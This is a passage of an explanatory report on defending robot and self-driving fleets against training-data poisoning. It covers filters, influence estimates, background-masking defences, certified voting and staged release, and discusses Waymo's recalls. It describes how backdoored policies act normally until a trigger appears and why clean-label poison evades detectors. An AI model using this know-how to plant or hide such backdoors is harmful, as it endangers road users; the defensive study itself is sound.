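A model with one parameter shows why subtracting a poisoned clip's update doesn't undo its effect. The parameter starts at 0, and each clip moves it halfway towards a target. A poisoned clip with a target of 10 moves it to 5, and an honest clip with a target of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the poisoned clip's movement of 5 gives −1.5, but training on the honest clip alone would have given 1. The honest clip pulled the parameter down only because the poisoned one had pushed it above 2. In a large network, millions of later steps depend on earlier ones in this way.

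Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model, and many methods only approximate the result of retraining without that data. Training on counterexamples can suppress a fault, but the developer has to know the cue that triggers it, and some of the fault may remain, as it did with the German-language backdoor. Training on general clean data can be even less effective, as it was with the poisoned lane detector.

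A developer can also plan ahead by dividing the data into ten parts, training a separate network on each and combining their outputs. A poisoned clip then affects only one network, which the developer can retrain on a tenth of the data. But each network learns from fewer rare events, and every car has to run all ten networks.

### Identifying contributors and protecting them

A developer who removes the car's identity from every clip protects its owner but can no longer see that ten of the twelve takeovers came from the same car. As a compromise, the developer could replace the identity with a random code and have a separate team hold the list that links codes to cars. Clips from the same car would still share a code, although a daily drive to the same school might reveal the owner. Changing the codes every month would give more privacy, but a driver who misled the fleet for ten months would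 look like ten drivers.

Apple's design prevents outsiders from telling whether two photos came from the same phone, because Apple, rather than the phone, signs the finished picture. The cloud service still checks the sensor's identity, and Husain and Nguyen report that, according to Apple's privacy notice, it passes sensor identifiers and some photo details to Apple. A fleet could hide its contributors from the public in the same way, but the developer would still need a way to link their recordings.

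Blurring faces and number plates also breaks the original signature. An approved program could check the original, blur it and sign the new version. The developer could then delete the original. Remote attestation would confirm which program ran, but not that the program behaves as it should.

Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this gap with a simulated cloud service. Two approved programs processed 27 photographs, passed the same checks and returned identical pictures. One also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. They did not test Apple's real service and do not claim that Apple keeps such data. In a fleet, an approved blurring program could keep the faces it was meant to hide, or alter a traffic light in the image before signing the result. Husain and Nguyen recommend independently checking what such programs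 do and limiting what they can store or send.

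## Why filters miss poisons that look normal

Recordings of a staged junction or a malicious takeover pass a signature check, so developers have to judge them by their content to keep them out of training. Most automatic filters assume that poisoned examples differ measurably from honest ones. This is true of many edited files, but much less often of real scenes with correct labels.

Robot researchers already filter outliers for reasons other than poisoning. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a filter for demonstrations spoiled by control errors such as jitter. It combines an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and tries to rebuild it, with a second method that flags examples with few close neighbours. Such a filter is suited to jitter because the fault is in the individual recording, but a poisoner has good reason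 to submit smooth movements that look ordinary.

### What the filters measure

In image classifiers, the best-known filters look at a network's internal features, the numbers that it computes in its later layers before giving an answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all the training examples with the same label and find the direction in which their features vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

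score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

Here r is the example's features, r̄ is the average for that label, and v is the direction of greatest variation. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the number of poisons they expect, and retrains. Activation clustering uses the same features but sorts each label's examples into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect.

The spectral filter worked well on mislabelled pictures. In one test, Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to a label with 5,000 clean ones, and the network misread 89.8% of test images that contained the backdoor trigger. The filter removed all but seven of the 500, and the retrained network misread 1.5%. With 250 poisoned images, the filter missed 57, too few to plant the backdoor again. The method failed on raw pixels because the poisons stood out only in the network's learned features. Tran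 and colleagues think they stood out there because the wrong labels make a network rely on the trigger.

Another approach is to estimate the influence of each example on a later result:

influence of z = loss without z − loss with z

A positive value means that training on z reduced the loss. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects a robot's success and uses the ranking to remove harmful or redundant ones. It is meant to improve the data rather than catch attackers. Tran and colleagues point out that influence estimates don't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on typical test examples. A developer would need at least one recording of a vehicle braking needlessly at a trailer to find the training clips that caused it. Influence is therefore more useful for investigating a known fault than for screening new data.

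A developer can also train several models on different parts of the data and look for examples where they disagree. If one driver supplied every needless stop behind the trailer, models that had not trained on that driver's clips would not predict braking there, and the stops would stand out. But if every part of the data contains similar poison, all the models will predict the braking. Rare but genuine events also cause disagreement, since a model that has never trained on a horse on a motorway will probably predict the wrong response to one.

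Other methods search the finished model for a backdoor, and Miller and colleagues cite several that don't need the poisoned training data. A typical search looks for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same output. Driving policies are designed to respond this way to some small objects, such as stop signs, which make a car brake in almost any scene. The search would therefore have to tell planted responses from intended ones. It would also have to cover cues other than small patches, such as another car's movements.

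### A spectral score on ten clips

Suppose a filter reduces the features of each of ten clips to one number along the direction v. Eight clips are honest and two are poisoned. The developer expects two poisoned clips, so the filter removes the three clips with the highest scores.

| | Separated groups | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clips | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
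| Poisoned clips | 12, 12 | 1, 1 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Score of each poisoned clip | 92.2 | 0.6 |
| Three highest honest scores | 29.2, 19.4, 11.6 | 10.2, 7.8, 4.8 |
| Clips removed | Both poisoned clips and the honest −3 | The honest −3, 3 and −2 |

When the groups overlap, the filter keeps both poisoned clips and removes the three most unusual clean ones. Those might be the clips of the deer, the ice and the overturned lorry that the fleet was meant to collect.

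Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated in this way if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² limits the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share. In the example, σ² is 3.5 and ε is 0.2, so the squared distance must be at least 105. It is 144 in the first case and 1 in the second. As poison becomes rarer, it has to stand out more for the guarantee to apply. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 0.1% about 77. The filter may still work at shorter distances, but the proof no longer promises it.

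Separation is harder with driving data because steering and braking don't have neat labels such as "bird". A developer might group all clips in which the car braked, but cars brake for many unrelated reasons. Tran and colleagues' filter still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets". That is mildly encouraging, but "pets" is a much narrower group than all clips of braking.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on clean-label poison in an image classifier. The filter was given the poisoned category and flagged 135 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. For most pairs of categories, it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The poisoned images overlapped with the unpoisoned ones, as in the right-hand column of the table.

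Detectors that look at a robot's actions can also miss attacks. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* reports that an outlier detector's catch rate fell from 96–98% for an older attack to 1–18% for newer ones. A check on the overall distribution of actions still flagged the newer attacks on the smaller of two models.

### When every clip is correct

When the images are real and the labels are correct, the poison is in how often two things appear together, such as the ball and the unusual sign, or the traffic lights and the billboards that Patel and colleagues placed beside them. Checking clips one at a time can't reveal this pattern, but a filter could search the whole dataset for suspicious pairs of objects and actions.

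Suppose 30% of all takeovers involve braking (an invented figure). The chance that at least 10 of 12 takeovers behind a particular trailer involve braking by luck is about 1 in 4,800, which would look like strong evidence if the software checked only that trailer. But if it checks 100,000 kinds of object, each seen in 12 takeovers, about 20 will show a pattern this strong by luck.

A person could review 20 false leads in a morning. But the list would probably be much longer, because it would also include real connections, such as drivers braking for fire engines, loose dogs and fallen branches. The software would also need to recognise the cue as a distinct object, and might miss a cue that was a colour, a position or a combination of common things.

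Reviewers also struggle with data that nobody has poisoned. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) notes that even experts can find it hard to tell which robot demonstrations are unreliable. In one of its examples, an operator picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The demonstration succeeds, but a robot that copies this grip may drop the spoon.

### A thousand false alarms for each poisoned clip

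Suppose one clip in 100,000 is poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of poisoned clips while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. No filter is known to do this well on staged fleet data. For every 100,000 clips,

false alarms per poisoned clip caught = (1% × 99,999) / (99% × 1) ≈ 1,010

In ten million clips, the filter would catch 99 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 100,000 unpoisoned ones. One person spending a minute on each flagged clip would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to check them all, and many of the clean-label poisons would still look harmless. The filter could wrongly flag only about one unpoisoned clip in 100,000 if it were to raise just one false alarm per poisoned clip.

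The developer could discard every clip that the filter flags. This would remove only 1% of the clips, but an outlier filter flags unusual clips much more often than ordinary ones. If 10,000 of the ten million clips show rare events and the filter flags half of them, the developer loses 5,000 clips of rare events to remove 99 poisons. Some of those clips would have taught the policy how to handle a child running into the street or a car on the wrong side of the road, so a strict filter could plausibly cause more accidents than the poison.

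The filter's usefulness depends on where in the pipeline it runs. In the earlier example of upload rules, 50 of 10,000 selected clips were staged. At the same error rates, the filter would raise only about two false alarms for each staged clip it caught. But the upload rules select unusual clips, so the honest clips at this stage are unusual too. If the filter wrongly flagged 20% of them, it would raise about 40 false alarms for each staged clip it caught. Mixing in randomly chosen clips would give the filter a better sample of ordinary driving.

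The developer doesn't know the real share of poisoned clips either. If nobody is attacking the fleet, every alarm is false, and after several months of false alarms the reviewers will probably stop looking closely. Miller and colleagues describe a related difficulty they call the embedded scenario, in which the developer has no set of examples that is certainly free of poison and so can't measure what clean data looks like. The developer would then need its own staff to record reference data on controlled roads, and these recordings would contain few of the odd events found in public traffic.

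### Hiding and swapping background objects

A counterfactual background test changes the scene and compares the policy's responses:

effect of an object = π_θ(a | o, g) − π_θ(a | o without the object, g)

If covering a billboard changes how a network classifies the traffic light beside it, the network is relying on something it should ignore. The developer can also insert the billboard into other scenes and check whether the network makes the same error there. These tests examine what the model learned, so they can find a false association even when every training clip was correct.

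Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, ran a test of this kind on real robots. They edited five demonstrations, a tenth of the data, so that two industrial arms would drop a part when a common workshop object lay in a certain place. The attack succeeded in eight to ten of ten trials, depending on the arm and the task. The defence separates the objects needed for the task from the rest of the workspace, uses the policy's attention to find suspicious areas in the background, and hides them before the policy chooses an action.

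On the sorting task, hiding those areas let the robot finish in all five trials with the trigger present. Fine-tuning on clean data, at three different levels, did not let it finish in any. The paper also reports one successful attack in five trials with the defence on, which is hard to reconcile with five completed tasks. The defence barely slowed the robot, which completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with it and 31 without it on a desktop graphics card, and 29 with it and 32 without it on a small onboard computer. The result is promising, but five trials on one task are too few to establish a reliable success rate.

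*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends vision-language-action models without requiring knowledge of which objects belong to the task. It first uses a small set of clean runs to establish the model's normal pattern of uncertainty across different parts of an image. If the pattern becomes abnormal, the software covers small regions one at a time. When covering a region returns the pattern to normal, the software fills that region in to match its surroundings and lets the robot continue.

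In simulation, this defence detected 3,989 of 4,000 runs with a trigger, across two different attacks, and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. It raised the robot's success rate in runs with a trigger from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the attack and the set of tasks. Image compression and added noise, which developers might try first, did not help.

On a real robot arm, the defence recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger. With the trigger present and no defence, the poisoned robot succeeded in one of 30 trials at moving strawberries and one of 30 at stacking blocks. The defence raised those totals to 15 and 24, close to the 17 and 28 the poisoned robot achieved without the trigger.

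Simpler defences have done worse against other attacks. Li and colleagues found that adding noise to camera images left BackdoorVLA's average success rate at about 76%. Having a language model screen the instructions for backdoor triggers lowered the rate to about 55%.

These tests would be harder to apply to a fleet. Zhang and colleagues assume that the trigger is in the background, and Fu and colleagues offer no guarantee for triggers that can't be separated from task objects. A billboard is background, but a trailer, a traffic cone and a braking car all matter to a driver. If the software removed the ball from a clip and the car no longer braked, the car would be behaving correctly. The test shows that the policy relies on an object, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

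There were no false alarms in 4,000 simulated runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075%. At that rate, one trip by each of Tesla's 1.3 million cars would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms. The rate would probably be higher on real roads, since Fu and colleagues exclude severe changes of environment from their claims. Both defences leave the backdoor in the model's parameters. No published study appears to have tested a background test or a training-data filter on a driving policy poisoned by physically staged scenes.

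### Voting among separately trained policies

A certified defence limits how much a given amount of poison can change, whatever the poison looks like, without having to detect it. The usual method is to train separate models on separate parts of the data, as in the earlier example with ten networks, and have them vote. A small number of poisons then can't overturn a clear majority.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, extended this to policies that learn from logged data. Their unit is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt with its actions and rewards. A hash of each trajectory decides which part it joins, so adding a trajectory can't move any of the others. If the policies vote on an action and K poisoned trajectories enter the data, the winning action can't change as long as

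votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2K

The factor of two is there because each corrupted policy can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Suppose 50 policies vote 38 to 12 for braking. The margin is 26, so the guarantee covers 12 poisoned trajectories. Twelve could at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 24, and a thirteenth could tie it. Replacing an honest trajectory with a poisoned one counts as two changes, because it can affect two parts.

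Wu and colleagues also calculate a minimum total reward that the policy will achieve despite a given number of poisons. This calculation assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true of traffic.

They tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a simple highway-driving simulator. Training more policies generally let the method tolerate more poison, and it tolerated the most in Freeway. The votes are closest at critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong, so the guarantee is weakest where a wrong action does the most harm. Counting votes over several recent steps helped in Freeway, where the right action changes slowly, but counting only the current step's votes was often better in Breakout and the driving simulator.

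By this rule, a vote among 50 policies can be certified against at most 24 poisoned trajectories, even if the vote is unanimous and the fleet has a million recordings. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned trajectory completely controls a policy. If a backdoor needs about 250 examples, as in the language-model experiments, splitting 250 poisoned examples across 50 parts would leave only about five for each policy. The attacker might need some 12,500 to reach 250 in every part. Voting may therefore protect against more poisoned trajectories than the guarantee covers, but nobody seems to have tested this on robots. If the attacker instead needs a fixed share of the data, splitting the data doesn't change that share.

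If the data is split into 50 parts, the developer must train 50 policies and run them all in every car. Each policy would learn from about four of 200 honest passes behind the trailer. The method also needs a fixed list of actions to vote on. A car can turn its wheel to any angle, so the developer would have to divide steering and braking into steps.

### What counts as one poisoned unit

A guarantee against 12 poisons has little meaning until the developer defines what counts as one poison, and a fleet's data has no natural unit like a single game of Freeway. The table shows what the guarantee in the 38-to-12 example would cover for different choices of unit, if the developer assigned each unit whole to one of the 50 policies.

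| Unit kept together | What 12 units cover | Who could exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A frame | 0.4 seconds of video at 30 frames a second | Anyone who appears in one ordinary clip |
| A trip | 12 trips | A commuter, in just over a working week |
| A driver | Everything that 12 drivers recorded | A bystander whose prop appears in 13 drivers' recordings |
| A place | Everything recorded at 12 places | An owner who stages scenes at 13 places |

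Grouping clips by driver works best against malicious takeovers, since one person's corrections then affect only one policy, however many they make. Grouping by place works better against a false sign or a billboard. The developer can't easily do both, because clips that share a driver would have to stay together, and so would clips that share a place. One commuter links two neighbourhoods and the next links those to a third, so nearly all the data from a city would end up in the same part.

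Keeping places together can also make the fleet less safe. All the clips from outside the school where children run out from behind the bins would go to one policy. Unless the other 49 had learned to slow down there from similar scenes elsewhere, they would outvote the only policy that had trained on that street. The margin that stops 12 poisoned places from changing a vote also stops 12 honest places from changing it.

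## What testing and staged release can catch

Poisoned clips that get past signature checks and filters help train a candidate model, the version the developer hopes to release next. The developer can still find the damage by testing the candidate before it controls any machines. Staged release gives the developer another chance to find it, because a small part of the fleet gets the update first and the rest get it only if it performs well there.

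### From a candidate model to the whole fleet

Companies differ in their steps, but a cautious developer would do something like this:

| Step | What the developer observes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Whether the candidate repeats a known mistake | Mistakes that no recording contains |
| Simulation | What the candidate's actions lead to, including crashes | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
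| Shadow evaluation | Where the candidate disagrees with the current policy on live inputs | What would have happened if the candidate had been in control |
| Small first group | Real results on a few machines | Situations that those machines don't meet |
| Wider release | Rarer failures, in more places | Faults whose cue has still not appeared |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Whether the fault goes away | Other faults that the earlier version has |

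Shadow evaluation is the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose a car waits at a junction under the current policy, while the candidate would have edged forward. The developer gets a record of the disagreement, but because the real car stayed where it was, the record can't show whether a cyclist would have swerved or a van would have let the car in. The candidate's choice also has no effect on the next image it receives, so small errors don't build up as they would on a real drive.

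Shadow evaluation runs a candidate policy alongside the current one, without letting it control the car, and compares their decisions. The comparison won't reveal a poisoned fault that the current policy already has, because the two policies will agree. Disagreement isn't always a bad sign, since a better policy also acts differently. If the two disagreed once an hour in each car (an invented rate), 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would produce 40,000 disagreements a day, far more than people could review. But because the candidate can't hurt anyone during shadow evaluation, the developer can run it on the whole fleet from the first day if the cars have enough computing power for two models.

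Companies publish little about how they release updates. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's expansion as a multi-step process with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, but Waymo doesn't appear to have published how many cars or miles each step involves, or which results would stop a release. California's rules are more specific. According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. It must also submit a structured safety case. These are conditions for a permit, though, and a company may release many updates after it gets one.

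### What 600,000 miles without a failure prove

Suppose 100 cars receive the candidate, and each drives 200 miles a day for 30 days. Together they cover

100 × 200 × 30 = 600,000 miles

and none of them has a serious failure. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

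e^(−λ · 600,000) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / 600,000 = 1 per 200,000 miles

The true rate may be much lower, but this test can't show that. The same 100 cars would need 1,500 days without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure per 10 million miles. Waymo's whole fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would need about seven and a half weeks. So for very rare faults, full release is the first test with enough miles. California's minimum of 50,000 miles would give a bound of only one failure per 17,000 miles, even with no failures.

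The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. A month of dry roads in Phoenix gives little information about ice, and it gives almost none about a backdoor whose trigger never appeared. For a fault that depends on a cue, the developer should count encounters with the cue instead of miles. If the cars met it k times and never failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure at each encounter is

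1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This bound is about 1% for 300 encounters and 14% for 20. With no encounters, there is no bound, and the policy could fail every time. Ordinary driving would not reveal this, because backdoored policies can perform almost normally without the trigger, as in the racing-game experiment.

If the cue occurs naturally once in 10 million miles, the 600,000 test miles have about a 6% chance of including it. Four weeks of shadow evaluation on a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have about an 80% chance, but someone would still have to find that one disagreement in a very long list. Both chances are zero if the cue is a prop that the attacker doesn't use until the release is complete.

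Poison that makes ordinary driving worse is much easier to find. Suppose cars on the current version brake hard once every 1,000 miles. A comparison group of 100 cars that keep this version would brake hard about 600 times in the month. If the poison made hard braking 20% more common, the cars with the candidate version would brake hard about 720 times. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 70, so the developer should stop the release if the gap is 120, even without knowing whether an attacker or an ordinary bug caused it.

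Serious crashes are too rare for this comparison. If the normal rate is one per 200,000 miles, the test cars would have about three in the month, or about six if a poison doubled the rate. But an unchanged policy would also have six or more by chance in about one month in 12. The developer has to rely on frequent minor events such as hard braking, which may not increase when serious crashes do.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

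Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks shows how hard it can be to confirm that a repair has worked, even when nobody planted the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, covers the first part of the sequence. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars better notice and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver.

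Waymo designed the new software to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be inside them. The update reached the fleet between 16 and 29 June. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but without passengers until 29 July. According to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, Waymo readmitted passengers gradually after simulation and testing, starting in Phoenix, with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami to follow.

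The repair was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the next set of recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It filed the new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo had not finished a remedy.

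So the June fix failed to keep cars out of closed lanes, which is what matters most to road workers. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* also said that the November incidents came after corrective actions for similar ones in May. But this doesn't show that the same fault returned. The November recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while the June one covered only the fifth. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo had also expanded its California service area in August. Its cars may therefore have driven many more freeway miles, and too many failures could have remained even if the June software made each mile safer.

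The May incidents show a weakness of replay. A developer who replayed the six Phoenix cases on new software would learn whether the cars now obeyed the signs on the ramps, but not what they would do at a gap between cones. Developers can add each incident to the regression tests, which check that old mistakes haven't come back, but these tests can't cover a new kind of incident, including one caused by a poisoner's new cue, until it has happened once.

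A small first group might have missed the autumn failures too. The earliest incident in the November recall came at least 98 days after the return to freeways, so a 30-day trial could easily have ended without one. Counting miles also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because failures came in clusters. Twelve of the 13 incidents in the June filing happened on two days, presumably because one closure can cause a failure in every car that reaches it. The number of different closures is a better measure. If the 600,000 test miles included 20 closures and the cars handled them all, by the formula above they could still fail at up to 14% of closures.

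California's ban on Waymo robotaxis from freeways will stay until the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To show with 95% confidence that the cars fail at no more than 1% of closures, Waymo would need them to handle about 300 different closures without a mistake.

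School buses may be a similar case. The recall described earlier covered software from August 2025 onwards, which suggests that the fault was new in that release. If so, running the new and old versions on the same school-bus scenes might have revealed it. In the filing, NHTSA records that all the affected vehicles had received the updated software. But the Austin school district counted at least five more violations after the reported fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

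### Tests designed with a poisoner in mind

Ordinary release tests rely on test data that nobody has manipulated. Suppose a developer randomly sets aside a tenth of a fleet's clips for testing, and ten of all the clips show a malicious driver braking for no reason behind an unusual trailer. On average, one of those ten ends up in the test set with braking marked as the correct answer, so a poisoned policy passes on that clip and a clean one fails.

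The developer therefore needs some test data that its own staff record and label, so that outsiders can't influence it. The people who choose the training clips shouldn't be able to edit it either. This data protects well against general degradation but, like the reference recordings for filters, will contain few of the odd objects that could serve as triggers.

A developer can test the effect of new data more directly by training a second model without it. The developer then runs both models on the same recordings, and people review the scenes where their actions differ. If only the model trained with the September uploads brakes behind the trailer, reviewers can search those uploads for the cause. This method keeps the training method and older data the same, unlike a comparison with the policy already on the road.

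Comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without the newest month doubles the amount of training, and the two models can differ by chance, as the *SilentCall* runs with different random seeds did. The developer might have to train each version several times to tell a real effect from chance. A patient attacker could also spread the poison evenly over ten months, so removing only the newest month would leave nine-tenths of it in both models. An earlier cut-off date would remove more of the poison, but the two models would then differ for many reasons unrelated to the attack.

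Checks by place and contributor can find damage that an average hides. Suppose a test set has 500 clips from each of 2,000 junctions, and the candidate model fails on every clip from one of them. Its overall score falls by only 0.05 percentage points, but its score at that junction is zero. The developer can also compare models trained with and without one car's clips or one operator's labels. This comparison helps less when many cars have recorded the same bystander's prop.

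The choice of cars for the first group also matters. Suppose a car based in one city passes a poisoned junction once every ten days. If all 100 test cars are in another city, they never pass it, but if they are split evenly among ten cities, including this one, the ten local cars pass it about 30 times in a month. That is enough to reveal a fault that appears there reliably. Waymo's choice to restart freeway trips in Phoenix instead let staff concentrate on one place. But the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents took different forms, so good results in one area were weak evidence about the other.

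Releasing a candidate update to cars spread across ten cities also exposes all ten to its faults at once. The developer can limit this exposure by keeping the number of cars in each city small and deciding in advance which results will stop the release. Without that decision, people who have worked on the update for months may be tempted to explain away its first failures.

### Keeping a version to go back to

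OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o within days because the fault was obvious and the older model was ready. A fleet developer also needs an earlier version ready to restore. That version has to work with the current maps and hardware, and the developer should test it regularly, since a version that nobody has run for six months may not start properly.

A "known good" version has only passed the tests run so far, so it helps to keep several versions from before and after each large addition of data. An older version is more likely to predate the poison, but restoring it also brings back old faults. For example, a Waymo version from early June 2026 would lack that month's freeway fix. Limits on where and when the cars drive should therefore be separate from the policy, so they stay in force after a rollback.

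A developer who restores an old policy must also restore the data. In a system like the 16-robot one, if the poisoned attempts stayed in the pool of new experience, the next rounds of training could teach the same fault again within minutes.

### The cost of waiting

Slow release leaves known faults on the road for longer. Suppose a fault causes two incidents a week across a fleet, and a new version removes it. If the new version reaches the fleet at an even pace over six weeks, half the cars lack it on average during that time, so the fault causes about six more incidents. A one-week release would reduce that to about one, so the slower release allows about five additional incidents.

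A slow release may still be worthwhile if new versions often have faults. Suppose a bad version would cause 100 incidents before a rollback if every car got it quickly, but only ten in a slow release. The slow release then prevents 90 incidents per bad version, so it is worthwhile if more than about one version in 18 is bad (5/90). All these figures are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones from past releases. A backdoor that stays inactive during the slow release shouldn't count towards the 90, because the delay wouldn't prevent its harm.

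Waymo's releases have gone out at very different speeds. The June freeway software took 13 days to reach the affected cars. A fix prompted by a crash on 8 May took much longer. A police officer had signalled a Waymo to stop, but the car lost sight of him behind other traffic, drove on and hit another vehicle. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car-news site AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September and finished in early November, about six months after the crash. It isn't public how much of that time went into development, testing or deliberate staging.

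Temporarily restricting where cars drive can remove much of the pressure to rush a software fix. In May, Waymo took its cars off freeways within a day, then spent four weeks on the software before starting to release it. The company lost some business, but during the pause no Waymo passenger was at risk of being driven into freeway roadworks. This method works when cars can avoid the hazard. A developer can't predict every junction where an officer will be directing traffic, so in such cases it has to choose between updating quickly and leaving the old fault in place for longer.

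This problem is worse for robot fleets that retrain within hours, since a 30-day trial of each new policy would defeat the purpose of learning so quickly. A developer could let a small group of supervised robots run the newest policy and give customers' robots a tested version once a week, so that a bad batch of data would no longer affect every shop and home the same afternoon. The drawbacks are that customers would get improvements several days later, and the supervised robots would collect their data under policies that nobody had fully tested.
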